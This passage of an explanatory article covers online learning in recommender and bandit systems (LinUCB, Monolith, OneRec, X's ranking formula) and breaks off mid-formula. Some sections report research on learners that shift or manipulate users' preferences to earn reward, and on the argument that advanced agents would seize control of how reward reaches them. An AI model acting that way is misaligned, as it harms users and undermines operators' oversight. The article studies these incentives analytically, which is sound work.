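# Online learning from live user feedback in recommender and bandit systems

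## What does it mean for a deployed system to keep learning from its users?

A machine learning system that learns online from live user feedback keeps training after its release. Operators of video feeds, news sites, shops and advertising networks log what people do with each item the system shows them, turn that behaviour into a score, and adjust the system so that high-scoring choices become more common. The adjustment may come minutes, hours or days later. Recommender systems, which pick items from a large catalogue for a particular person, are the most familiar example. Some of them use bandit algorithms, which learn by trying an option and observing only that option's payoff.

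When someone watches 38 seconds of a 40-second clip about sourdough bread on a short-video app, the app records the watch time and becomes more likely to show them baking clips next. In a public description of its For You feed, TikTok (2023) lists finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest, which gets more weight than a weak sign such as the viewer and creator living in the same country. New users can pick some categories at the start, but the feed relies mostly on their behaviour. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, contrast this with older social networks, where people began by choosing whom to follow, and conclude that TikTok's users have less explicit control.

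A video feed can change in response to a viewer's behavior in two ways. Watch history is usually one of the model's inputs, so even a model with fixed weights (its internal numbers) will recommend different clips to someone who has just watched a baking video. The weights themselves can also change, which alters recommendations for that viewer and many similar viewers. Online learning means changing the weights. The two look alike to the viewer, and TikTok's description of a system that learns from every interaction fits either.

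### The vocabulary, with the feed as example

The feed's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick a clip, given what it knows about the viewer and the moment. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. In the simplest feed it is seconds watched, so the reward for the sourdough clip is 38. Operators often combine several signals. *TAGR* (2026), a paper on a recommender for live-stream advertising on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes a reward that covers both engagement and commercial value. Watch time is only a rough measure of what viewers like. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Qin et al., 2025) points out that a video's length skews it.

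Reward arrives clip after clip, and a learner's *horizon* is how far ahead the rewards that count towards its objective reach. The usual way to set it is a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward. The value of showing a clip now is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the seconds the viewer watches of this clip, r₁ of the next one, and so on. Suppose a shocking clip would hold the viewer for 30 seconds but sour the session, so that they watch 10 seconds of each of the next three clips and close the app. A gentler clip would hold them for 20 seconds, and so would each of the three after it. With γ = 0.9 the shocking clip is worth about 54 and the gentler one about 69. With γ = 0 the sums shrink to 30 and 20 and the order reverses; the switch comes at a γ of about 0.54. A learner with γ = 0 is a *myopic learner*, one whose objective counts only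 the immediate reward.

In this example the longer horizon happens to favour the kinder clip, but the same formula would equally favour a clip that left the viewer unable to put the phone down, if that raised later watch time by as much.

*Exploration* means showing items other than the current best guess in order to learn about them. Without it, a feed would never learn that the baker also likes chess. TikTok says it intentionally mixes in videos that do not match a viewer's expressed interests, mainly for variety. It says this also gives the system better information about what is popular with a wider range of audiences.

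Data are *on-policy* when the policy being trained chose the clips that produced them, and *off-policy* when some other policy did, such as last month's version of the feed. Off-policy logs are plentiful, but they contain no reactions to clips that the old version never played. AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) describes a loop in which the current policy depends on stored experience and affects the new data that come in, which then shape later versions. The Kuaishou system in *TAGR* periodically draws candidate items from its current policy, and a separate reward model estimates their value. The reward model learns from the stream of user behaviour, so part of the reward is a forecast of how people would react.

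An *A/B test* is a randomised experiment that gives different groups of users different versions of a system. If half the viewers get a feed that updates every minute and half get one that updates every night, any difference in watch time between the halves is due to the schedule or to chance. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to train on live data, and reports an A/B test on one of the company's advertising models. On each of seven days, the version that kept learning from live traffic had an AUC 14 to 18 per cent higher than the version that learned in batches. AUC measures how reliably a model ranks items that users clicked above items they ignored. The test, which ByteDance ran on its own system, showed better prediction but did not measure whether either version changed its users.

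### Three arrangements

Whether a deployed model goes on receiving reward depends on what its operator does with the logs.

| Arrangement | Weights after release | What the 38 seconds do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Never change | Enter the viewer's history, which the model takes as input; no reward reaches the weights |
| Successor models | Stay fixed until the operator swaps in a new version | Go into a log on which the operator trains the next version |
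| Continuously updated model | Change in short cycles | Become reward in an update to the model that chose the clip |

In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replayed a large trace of ByteDance traffic and found that accuracy fell quickly while the serving model went without updates, then recovered sharply at the next one. Liu and colleagues explain that recommenders go stale because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next, whereas visual and linguistic patterns barely change over long periods.

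Some companies update different models within a single product on different schedules. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a service that both recommends and generates videos. Its recommender trains continuously on a stream of impressions, clicks, watch time, and conversions such as purchases. The models that plan and produce the videos update only periodically, in full batches, to keep training stable.

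The line between successors and continuous updating is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Monolith sends updated embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual users and videos, to its serving machines every few minutes. It updates the rest of the network there once a day, preferably when traffic is low, so the deployed model combines parameters of different ages. The Kuaishou system trains continuously on small batches but copies the results to its serving machines only from time to time, so a viewer's reaction does not take effect immediately.

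The arrangements differ in whether a model's influence on people can affect later training. A frozen model may change its viewers, but no later update can favour the choices that changed them. With successors, people whom version one has influenced supply the logs for version two. With continuous updating, this feedback occurs within a single model, many times a day. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they observe that practitioners commonly rely on offline training to keep a learner from benefiting from its influence on people. They call this protection potentially brittle, because people who do not know that offline training serves as a safeguard can remove it by accident.

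### Who receives the reward?

A learning feed runs on two pieces of software, a policy and a training algorithm. The policy uses the viewer's history to rank a set of candidate clips in a fraction of a second. The training algorithm updates the policy's weights using records of what the policy showed and what people did. In large companies the two usually run on separate machines. Yu and colleagues describe the standard layout as a training cluster that learns from the stream of interactions, an inference cluster that answers users' requests, and a parameter server that passes updated weights from the training cluster to the inference cluster.

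A textbook update rule shows where the reward goes. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, a myopic learner's update after one clip is

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the feed's information about the viewer, a for the clip it showed, π(a | x) for the probability that the policy assigns to that clip, r for the reward and α for a small step size. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(a | x) makes the same clip more likely for a similar viewer next time. The reward scales the step, so 38 seconds moves the weights further than 3 seconds would. The training algorithm uses r to update the policy, but r is not an input to the policy itself.

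A policy can therefore come to favour choices that earn reward without containing any representation of reward. In actual feeds, the separation between policy and reward is less clear. Several commenters on *Models don't get reward*, an essay that argues for strict separation, objected that many reinforcement learning systems include a value function, a component that training fits directly to the reward, and that some systems plan by consulting predicted rewards. A feed that ranks clips by predicted watch time is similar, since its scores are forecasts of the reward. The 38 seconds also reach the running policy as an entry in the viewer's history, where they serve as information about the viewer.

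Training and serving can share the same machines. Yu and colleagues propose a system that does some of its training on the serving machines, using processors that would otherwise be idle. Ranking a clip and changing the weights are still separate operations, even when one computer does both.

### Why people as the source of reward matter

Theorists who study advanced AI have reason to look at these systems. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealised agent which learns its goal from reward has an incentive to take control of how the reward reaches it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts interference with people's feedback as one form of the problem. In a video feed, the reward comes from people. The 38 seconds are something a person did, and what that person does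 next month depends partly on what the feed plays until then. The agent in the theoretical argument is far more capable than a ranking model, so the argument by itself is not evidence that feeds behave this way. But feeds are already in use (the Kuaishou advertising system reaches more than 400 million people a day), and researchers can run experiments on them.

Three claims about systems that keep learning from their users are easy to confuse: that users change, that the system earns more reward when they change, and that the system changes them because doing so earns it more reward.

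Users' tastes can change while they use a system. Someone with no interest in bread might open an app and, two months later, watch baking clips to the end. Tastes also change with the seasons, friends and the news, so attributing the change to the feed requires comparing that person with similar people who saw something else. The drift that led ByteDance's engineers to train on live data is good evidence that behaviour changes, but it doesn't show the cause.

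A change in users can raise or lower the learner's reward. If a feed fills up with baking, for example, the user may get bored and leave. The learner gains only if its reward is higher than it would have been had the person stayed the same. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, as someone who now watches only baking would be.

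The claim that the learner changes people *because* doing so increases its reward is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the extra reward from changed viewers pushed the policy towards the choices that changed them. Suppose two feeds show the same person the same run of baking clips, one because the person already watches them and the other because earlier updates favoured clips after which people went on to watch more. The viewer could not tell the feeds apart, and neither could a researcher who recorded only what each feed showed and how the viewer's tastes changed. The researcher would have to alter the learner, for instance its horizon or update schedule, and see whether its choices changed.

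A learner's incentive to change people's preferences and its actual effect on them need separate evidence. As Krueger and colleagues note, a learner with no such incentive may still change preferences incidentally. A learner that does have the incentive may never act on it, because it lacks the capacity or data, or by chance.

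## How does a contextual bandit learn from clicks?

A contextual bandit is a simple learner that keeps updating on live user feedback. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. The learner chooses among several arms, each with an unknown average payoff. On a website, the arms are the items the site could show. "Contextual" means the learner also has information about the visitor, so the best arm can differ between visitors.

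Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the problem for the main news panel on Yahoo!'s front page. Every visit goes through the same steps:

1. The system observes a context, a list of numbers that describes the visitor and the candidate articles.
2. It chooses one article, based on what happened on earlier visits.
3. It receives a reward, 1 for a click and 0 for no click. An article's average reward is therefore its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click.
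4. It updates its estimates with the context, the article and the reward.

In step 3, the system observes a reward only for the article it chose. If a good article happens to get no clicks in its first ten showings, a system that always shows the article it currently rates highest will drop it and never learn that it is good. Researchers measure the clicks lost to such mistakes as *regret*, which is the expected clicks from the best choice at every visit minus the learner's expected clicks.

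The crudest form of exploration is epsilon-greedy. The system shows a random article on a small share ε of visits, and the article it predicts will do best on the rest. Because the random choice ignores past results, an article that has already done badly a thousand times gets, on average, as many of these exploratory visits as one that nobody has seen.

### LinUCB and Thompson sampling

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms direct exploration to the articles they know least about. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and show the article with the highest total. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced, does this with contexts. It assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context:

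E[r | x, a] = xᵀθₐ*

Here x is the context, with d entries, and θₐ* is a list of d unknown weights for article a. For each article the algorithm stores a d × d matrix Aₐ, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list bₐ, which starts as zeros. After showing article a to a visitor with context x and receiving reward r, it updates both:

Aₐ ← Aₐ + x xᵀ
bₐ ← bₐ + r x

Aₐ thus records which kinds of visitor have seen the article, and bₐ records which kinds clicked. The estimated weights are

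θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ

This is ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that keeps the weights small while data are scarce. The uncertainty about visitor x is the confidence width

α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

which shrinks as more visitors like x see the article. If readers' reactions are independent of one another given their contexts, the estimate lies within this width of the true click rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2). For 95 per cent confidence, α is about 2.36. Li and colleagues note that this may be larger than necessary, and they tuned α on data. The selection rule is to show the article with the highest value of

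xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

If the context has a single entry that always equals 1, the estimate becomes clicks divided by (showings + 1), and the width becomes α divided by the square root of (showings + 1). With α = 0.5, an established article with 10 clicks in 99 showings scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A new article with no clicks in 3 showings scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the system shows the new one. If users click it once in its next few showings and not again, the system keeps choosing it through its 22nd showing. Its score then drops to 0.148, and the system goes back to the established article.

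This version learns about each article separately. Li and colleagues also give a hybrid version with an extra set of weights that all articles share, so clicks on one article affect the estimates for others.

Thompson sampling explores by choosing articles with some randomness. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each article's weights, which ridge regression supplies as a normal distribution centred on θ̂ₐ with covariance Aₐ⁻¹. At each visit, it draws one set of weights per article and shows the article whose drawn weights predict the most clicks. An article with few showings has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets shown. Unlike LinUCB, Thompson sampling can choose different articles for the same visitor and data. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a system that sends recommendations to sales representatives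 and uses Thompson sampling for its low delay at serving time.

### The Yahoo! front page

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on recorded traffic. For a random slice of visits in May 2009, Yahoo! showed articles picked at random from a pool that editors maintained. The researchers tuned the algorithms on one day's log of about 4.7 million events and compared them on about 36 million events from the following week. They described each visitor with six numbers, five for the visitor's closeness to each of five groups of readers with similar tastes and one constant.

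To estimate how an algorithm would have done on these visits, Li and colleagues replayed the log. The algorithm under test picks an article for each logged visitor. If its pick matches the article the visitor actually saw, it receives the logged click or non-click and updates. Otherwise the evaluator discards the event. Because Yahoo! had picked the logged article at random from K candidates, a match has probability 1/K whatever the algorithm does, so the remaining events are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that a replay has the same distribution of outcomes as a live run, provided that visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution. On average, the replay keeps only one event in K.

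They divided the traffic into a learning bucket, where the algorithm explores, and a deployment bucket, where it shows readers its current best guess. The increases in click rate below are relative to an epsilon-greedy algorithm that doesn't use reader information.

| Algorithm | Reader information | Lift, deployment | Lift, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | No | 0% | 18.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, linear model | Yes | 10.8% | −1.2% |
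| LinUCB | Yes | 12.5% | 24.2% |

The paper is known for its 12.5 per cent gain. Most of that gain came from using information about readers, since epsilon-greedy with the same linear model gained 10.8 per cent. The uncertainty bonus mainly reduced the clicks lost to exploration. It mattered more when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the events to learn from, the hybrid version of LinUCB gained 20.1 per cent in deployment.

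These are offline results from single runs. The replay method could not have detected any influence of the algorithm on readers, because the next visitor comes from the log regardless of what the algorithm showed the previous one.

### Weighting clicks by their probability

Replay in its basic form needs a log in which every article had the same chance. Inverse-propensity weighting works with any log in which each choice was random and the system recorded its probability. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built Microsoft's Decision Service around this method. For each visit the service logs the context x, the action a, the reward r and the probability p with which it chose that action. From N logged visits, the estimated average reward of any policy π is

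V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} · rₜ / pₜ

where 1{…} equals 1 if the policy would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 visits and shows item A with probability 0.8 and item B with probability 0.2. A appears 800 times and gets 40 clicks, and B appears 200 times and gets 16. A gets more clicks because more people see it. To correct for this, the bandit divides each click by the probability of showing that item, so a click on A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a click on B as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated click rate is 40 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 0.05 for always showing A and 16 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.08 for always showing B, so B is the better item.

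Ordinary click rates give the same answer here (40/800 and 16/200) because the probabilities were the same at every visit. The two methods come apart when the site already personalises:

| Visitors | Item | Probability | Showings | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 by day | A | 0.8 | 400 | 40 |
| 500 by day | B | 0.2 | 100 | 12 |
| 500 by night | A | 0.2 | 100 | 2 |
| 500 by night | B | 0.8 | 400 | 16 |

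B has the higher click rate both by day and by night. Its overall click rate is lower, at 28/500 = 0.056 against 42/500 = 0.084 for A, because the site showed A mostly to daytime visitors, who click more on everything. The weighted estimates, 0.06 for A and 0.08 for B, correctly rank B above A. We can also estimate from the same log that showing A by day and B by night, a policy nobody has run, would give a click rate of 0.07.

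An operator can therefore compare many policies on one set of data. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. Rarely shown items make the estimates noisy, because a click on an item shown with probability 0.01 counts 100 times. An item with probability zero gets no estimate.

### Bandits in service

The largest early deployment of the Decision Service ordered articles on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. The system showed a random article on 33 per cent of decisions and deployed a new model every five minutes. It waited ten minutes before using any visit for training, because otherwise articles that attract fast clicks, such as clickbait, would gain a temporary advantage. In A/B tests against the editors' ordering, clicks rose by more than 25 per cent on one panel and by 5.3 per cent on another with ten times the traffic.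 Sessions per user and session length held steady or improved, which is some evidence that the new ordering did not drive people away during the tests.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured what happens when learning stops. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73 per cent as many clicks as a freshly trained policy on the next day and 46 per cent as many on the day after. They attribute the decline to new articles and to breaking news that shifts readers' interests but, as with the drift at ByteDance, the decline alone does not show the cause.

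Microsoft also sold a cloud service of this type, Azure Personalizer. Its *Personalizer documentation* barred new instances from 20 September 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. Other companies still run bandits:

- Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe a LinUCB system at the American retailer Target that picks and orders 7 of 18 rows of recommendations on product pages. The company retrains it daily. In an A/B test of almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9 per cent on the website and 2.4 per cent in the app, against a fixed order.
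- *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports a Thompson sampling system that chooses the preview image for short videos. After the initial launch, a composite measure of engagement that includes watch time and likes rose by 3.23 per cent. The operator has since rolled the system out fully.
- *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward that matters there arrives late, so the algorithm updates on partial signals in the meantime. After A/B tests, Spotify rolled out a method based on this work to all users.
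- *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers a live test in which LinUCB chose among five push messages. The operator reserved 10 per cent of traffic for random choices, so each message kept a probability of at least 0.02.

The thumbnail team's gains grew over the course of the experiment, which the team attributes to the algorithm moving from exploration to exploitation. That is plausible, but gains would also grow if viewers gradually became more responsive to the new thumbnails, and the rising gains alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

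### Why the basic bandit has no reason to change its users

Replay and inverse-propensity weighting both assume a stationary environment. As Agarwal and colleagues define it, each context is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and so is the reward for a given context and action. What the system shows one visitor therefore doesn't affect who comes next or what that person will click.

Under this assumption, the expected number of clicks over T visits is a sum of T separate terms:

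E[μ(x₁, a₁)] + E[μ(x₂, a₂)] + … + E[μ(x_T, a_T)]

where μ(x, a) is the click rate of item a with visitor x. The choice a₁ cannot alter x₂ or the function μ. It affects later terms only through what the system learns from it. A bandit does give up clicks now for clicks later when it explores, but the return on that investment is better information about users as they already are.

Suppose a weather story earns 5 clicks per 100 showings and a celebrity story earns 4, but people who read celebrity stories develop a taste for them and then click on 10 in 100. A learner that planned for the same reader's next ten visits might start with the celebrity story. The basic bandit shows the weather story because its model treats the next visitor as a new draw from the same population. It will show celebrity stories to a reader who already has the taste, if the context reflects it, but it doesn't choose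 stories in order to create that taste.

The formula for LinUCB's confidence width requires weaker assumptions, since the mix of contexts can drift as long as each article's weights stay fixed. But regret compares the learner with the best choice for the visitors who came, so a policy would get no credit for attracting a more profitable audience.

Deployed systems routinely violate the assumption. Yahoo!'s reader features included past behaviour on its sites, MSN's contexts included the topics a reader had clicked on, and Target's include whether the shopper recently viewed the same product. All of these depend partly on what the site showed earlier. Krueger and colleagues distinguish two ways the assumption can fail. In *covariate shift*, the mix of users changes, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories gains readers with extreme views and loses moderates. In *concept shift*,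 a user's interests change, as when seeing a false story makes it seem more accurate and so, presumably, more interesting.

When the assumption fails, even a learner that counts only immediate reward can, under some conditions, come to exploit the change in its users. Delayed rewards also weaken the argument. If the reward for recommending a podcast includes listening over the following several weeks, it includes some of the recommendation's effects on the listener.

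### Bandits that shape who arrives

Some theorists have removed the assumption on purpose. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study a platform whose past successes affect who comes next. Their example is a news site that publishes liberal articles and so attracts more liberal readers. Each visitor likes some items and never clicks on the rest, and the platform cannot see which. The probability that the next visitor likes item a is

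Nₐ^α / (N₁^α + N₂^α + … + N_m^α)

where m is the number of items, Nₐ is the item's initial popularity plus all the clicks it has earned so far, and α (unrelated to LinUCB's α) sets how strongly success attracts similar people.

The simulations use two items, each with initial popularity 1, and α = 1. People who like item 1 click on it half the time, and people who like item 2 click on it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose that early luck gives item 2 nine clicks and item 1 none. Now only 1 visitor in 11 likes item 1, so showing it earns about 0.045 clicks per visit, while showing item 2 earns about 0.27. A learner that optimises only for the next click keeps showing item 2 and never earns more than 0.3 clicks per visit. If the platform shows item 1 instead, it takes about 56 visits on average before both items earn the same number of clicks per visit, and the platform gives up roughly ten clicks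 along the way. After that, the share of visitors who like item 1 keeps growing and the click rate climbs towards 0.5.

Standard UCB can fail badly here. If a user who dislikes the best item is shown it and doesn't click, UCB lowers its estimate for that item and shows it less often. Meanwhile, other items collect clicks and attract more users who prefer them. Shah and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, UCB never gets a click on the best item, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of visits.

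Exploring at random and then committing to the apparent winner is not optimal either, because early clicks on poor items have already shifted the audience. Balanced Exploration keeps the audience mixed by always showing the item with the fewest clicks so far, until every item has reached a set number. It then commits to the item that needed the fewest showings to get there. For α = 1, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than the square of the logarithm of the number of visits in this model, and the regret of Balanced Exploration grows only slightly faster than that.

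Shah and colleagues conclude that, once the evidence is strong enough, a platform can benefit by "purposefully shifting the arrivals to a profit-maximizing population", and they design their algorithm to change the user base efficiently. They support this with proofs and simulations of a simple model in which each person visits once and nobody's tastes change. They add that real audiences may forget past experiences, or may include people put off by one group's presence, and that either could reverse some of the gains.

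In some later work, the learner's choices also affect users' preferences or the number of users. In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021), the learner pays people to choose one item until that item dominates, and can then rely on the preferences that the payments helped to build. In *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* (2021), the number of users in each round depends on earlier choices. The paper does not use ordinary reinforcement learning because the platform gets only one run, and unrestricted exploration would leave it with no users.

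## How do large recommenders update on live feedback?

LinUCB can score every article on a news front page each time a reader arrives. A social or video feed has far too many items for that, so it narrows the catalogue in stages and runs its most compute-intensive model only on the remaining candidates.

### From a catalogue to one score

The social network X published code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Researchers called that release redacted, according to Çelebi (2026), in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*, but the company has added to it since. In notes that accompany the May 2026 version, X (2026) sets out the path from millions of posts to a ranked feed. Take a post about sourdough by someone the viewer does not follow:

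1. The system loads the viewer's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow.
2. Retrieval gathers candidates. Recent posts from followed accounts come from one store. The sourdough post arrives by another route: one neural network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system takes the posts whose lists match the viewer's most closely.
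3. Filters remove posts that are too old, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
4. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of 15 actions on the post. The list includes liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post.
5. A weighted sum turns the 15 predictions into one score. The system then marks down repeated authors, adjusts posts from outside the viewer's network and shows the highest scorers.

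The formula in the last step is

score = w₁ · P(action₁) + w₂ · P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ · P(action₁₅)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights in a post's score, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. A post about sourdough has a 10 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a reply and 0.05 per cent of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.14. A post that starts a political quarrel has chances of 4, 4 and 0.2 per cent, so it scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.20. If a reply were worth 2 instead of 5, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.08, and the sourdough post would rank higher. The order switches at a reply weight of 3. The predicted chances stay the same, so whoever sets the weights can change the ranking without retraining anything.

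This type of ranker uses likes as training labels. Training improves the network's predictions of likes, and the system optimizes for likes only when it sorts posts by the weighted sum of its predictions. Each term in the sum concerns only the post being scored, so the ranking does not account for how showing that post affects the user's response to later ones.

### One click's way back into the model

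ByteDance's Monolith, a system from 2022, updates its model from users' clicks. It writes each click to one queue and the features behind the recommendation, such as the identities of the viewer and the advertisement, to another. A program called the online joiner matches the two by a key unique to each request, producing a training example with the features as input and the click as label.

Some feedback comes late. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who buys an item days after seeing it. The joiner cannot hold every unmatched record in memory for that long, so it moves older ones to disk and searches there when a late action has no match in memory. By the time the purchase reaches the model, its weights are usually different from the ones used to choose the item.

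People ignore most of what a feed shows them, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the non-clicks to reduce the imbalance with clicks. This sampling inflates the predicted click rate. If the true rate is 1 per cent and training keeps one non-click in ten, the training data contain one click for every 9.9 non-clicks, and the model learns a rate of about 9 per cent. Monolith corrects for this when it serves recommendations, in this example by subtracting ln 10 from the log-odds, which brings the prediction back to 1 per cent.

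A training machine then reads the example straight from the stream, fetches the current parameters, computes the gradient and writes the updated parameters back. The same examples also go to long-term storage, and engineers use them to retrain the model when its design changes.

The new parameters still have to reach the servers that answer users. The whole model is several terabytes, too large to copy every few minutes, so Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that training has changed since the last transfer and sends only those. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change every minute, Monolith has to send about 400 megabytes a minute. The viewer and the advertisement have new embeddings within minutes of the click. Users and items that appear only a handful of times get no embedding, so the weights may hold nothing specific to a new user after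 their first clicks.

To measure the value of shorter intervals, Liu and colleagues used a public week of advertising clicks. They trained a model on five days and then replayed the other two in order, alternately testing the model on a slice of data and training on it. A smaller slice stands for a shorter interval between transfers. The scores are AUC, here on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking:

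| Interval | With online training | Batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Shorter intervals gave better results each time, though halving the last interval added only 0.02. These gains are tiny next to the 14 to 18 per cent in ByteDance's live advertising test. That test used a different model and did not vary the interval, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from faster updates. The company still transfers embeddings as often as computing resources and reliability allow.

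Monolith accepts some loss of recent updates when a server fails, because it backs up its training parameters only once a day. If each of 1,000 parameter servers has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days and loses a day's learning from about 15,000 of 15 million users. Liu and colleagues found that this loss did almost no harm to the model.

### What has changed since 2022

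*ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the shopping platform Shopee, describes hourly or daily fine-tuning on fresh data as a common industrial workaround for shifting user behaviour. However, a model that follows recent data closely can mistake a passing pattern for a lasting one. After a day of heavy discounts, for example, it may overestimate how many people will buy luxury goods the next day. To reduce this problem, the Shopee team trains on copies of the data with artificial fluctuations added, which raised sales value per user by 2.33 per cent in a live test. The platform itself causes some of the shifts the paper lists, such as flash sales and marketing campaigns.

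Engineers have also made the switch from old to new parameters smoother. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a serving system that handles up to 60,000 requests per second. When an earlier version rebuilt its software during live traffic, the slowest responses took two to three times as long. The current version prepares and checks the replacement separately, then redirects requests to it.

The larger change is the move to generative recommenders, which give each item a code of a few tokens and generate the code of the next item much as a language model generates the next word. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich et al., 2026) reports a test at Yandex Music in which one such model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages. The number of active users rose by 1.41 per cent.

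Gryphon-v2 trains its candidate generator on items that drew positive feedback from listeners, and the deployed model keeps receiving updates from recent interactions. The ranker learns to imitate the scores of a larger teacher model and never trains on listeners' reactions directly. The teacher reads up to 8,000 past events per listener and is refreshed daily, but it needs too much compute to serve at full scale. Fixed weights then combine the scores for different behaviours, as in X's formula. Lipkina and colleagues stress that the ranker's training is supervised imitation, not reinforcement learning.

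### Reinforcement learning on a video feed

Kuaishou first trains OneRec to predict which videos people went on to watch, using examples from the company's older recommender. It then uses reinforcement learning because, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model could not surpass the older recommender through imitation alone.

The reward, called the P-Score, comes from a separate network that predicts a viewer's clicks, long views, likes and other responses to a video and combines them into one score. This score replaces a hand-tuned weighted sum, but engineers still decide how much each behaviour counts by setting its weight when they train the network.

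After release, training runs on the live stream of behaviour. For a random 1 per cent of the users in the training data, the process is:

1. A recent copy of the model generates 512 candidate videos for the user.
2. The reward network gives each candidate a P-Score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the group and divides by the standard deviation. Four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would get −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.
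4. Training makes the above-average videos more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far each update can go.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, the updated parameters go to the machines that generate candidates.

OneRec's other training signal also favours long viewing. The model still learns by imitation, but only from the half of sessions with the longest play time.

Making weak candidates less likely led the model to produce more codes that matched no video, so Kuaishou added a second reward for valid codes. It can also add rewards for commercial aims or for giving new videos an audience.

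OneRec's reward, the P-Score, is predicted by a network trained on people's actual behaviour, so OneRec can receive reward for a video no one has watched. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) explains that operators accept predicted rewards because there are too few reactions to items that users actually saw, and because trying uncertain items on live traffic hurts performance. This approach avoids the clicks a bandit loses through exploration, but it relies on the model's predictions. Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system updates its generator against such a reward model only intermittently, which, according to *TAGR*, keeps learning stable while the streams change.

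OneRec's successor also tried using real user reactions as reward. In live tests, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training with either a reward model or real feedback increased viewing time and interactions. The reward model did more to increase interactions such as likes, while real feedback did more to increase time spent in the app.

Reinforcement learning in these systems does not always involve planning ahead. In OneRec, the P-Score covers the viewer's response to one video, so the discount factor is effectively zero. The live results are also mostly engagement figures. *OneRec* (2025), an earlier paper, reports a test on 1 per cent of Kuaishou's main traffic in which total watch time rose by 1.68 per cent and average viewing time per video by 6.56 per cent. Without its preference-training step, the same model gained 1.21 per cent in watch time. *Multi-Decoder OneRec*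 (2026) reports a seven-day test on the short-video app Kwai in Brazil. The tested model added separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with its own quota. Compared with the single-generator version, time per device rose by 0.37 per cent and the number of users who came back after seven days rose by 0.19 per cent.

### Looking past the next item

For a recommender to plan, its reward has to include what happens after the item on screen. YouTube deployed an early large system of this kind in 2019. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest*, describe it as a REINFORCE recommender that learns from logs with two corrections. It changes the textbook update in two places:

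θ ← θ + α · [π(a | x) / β(a | x)] · R · ∇ log π(a | x)

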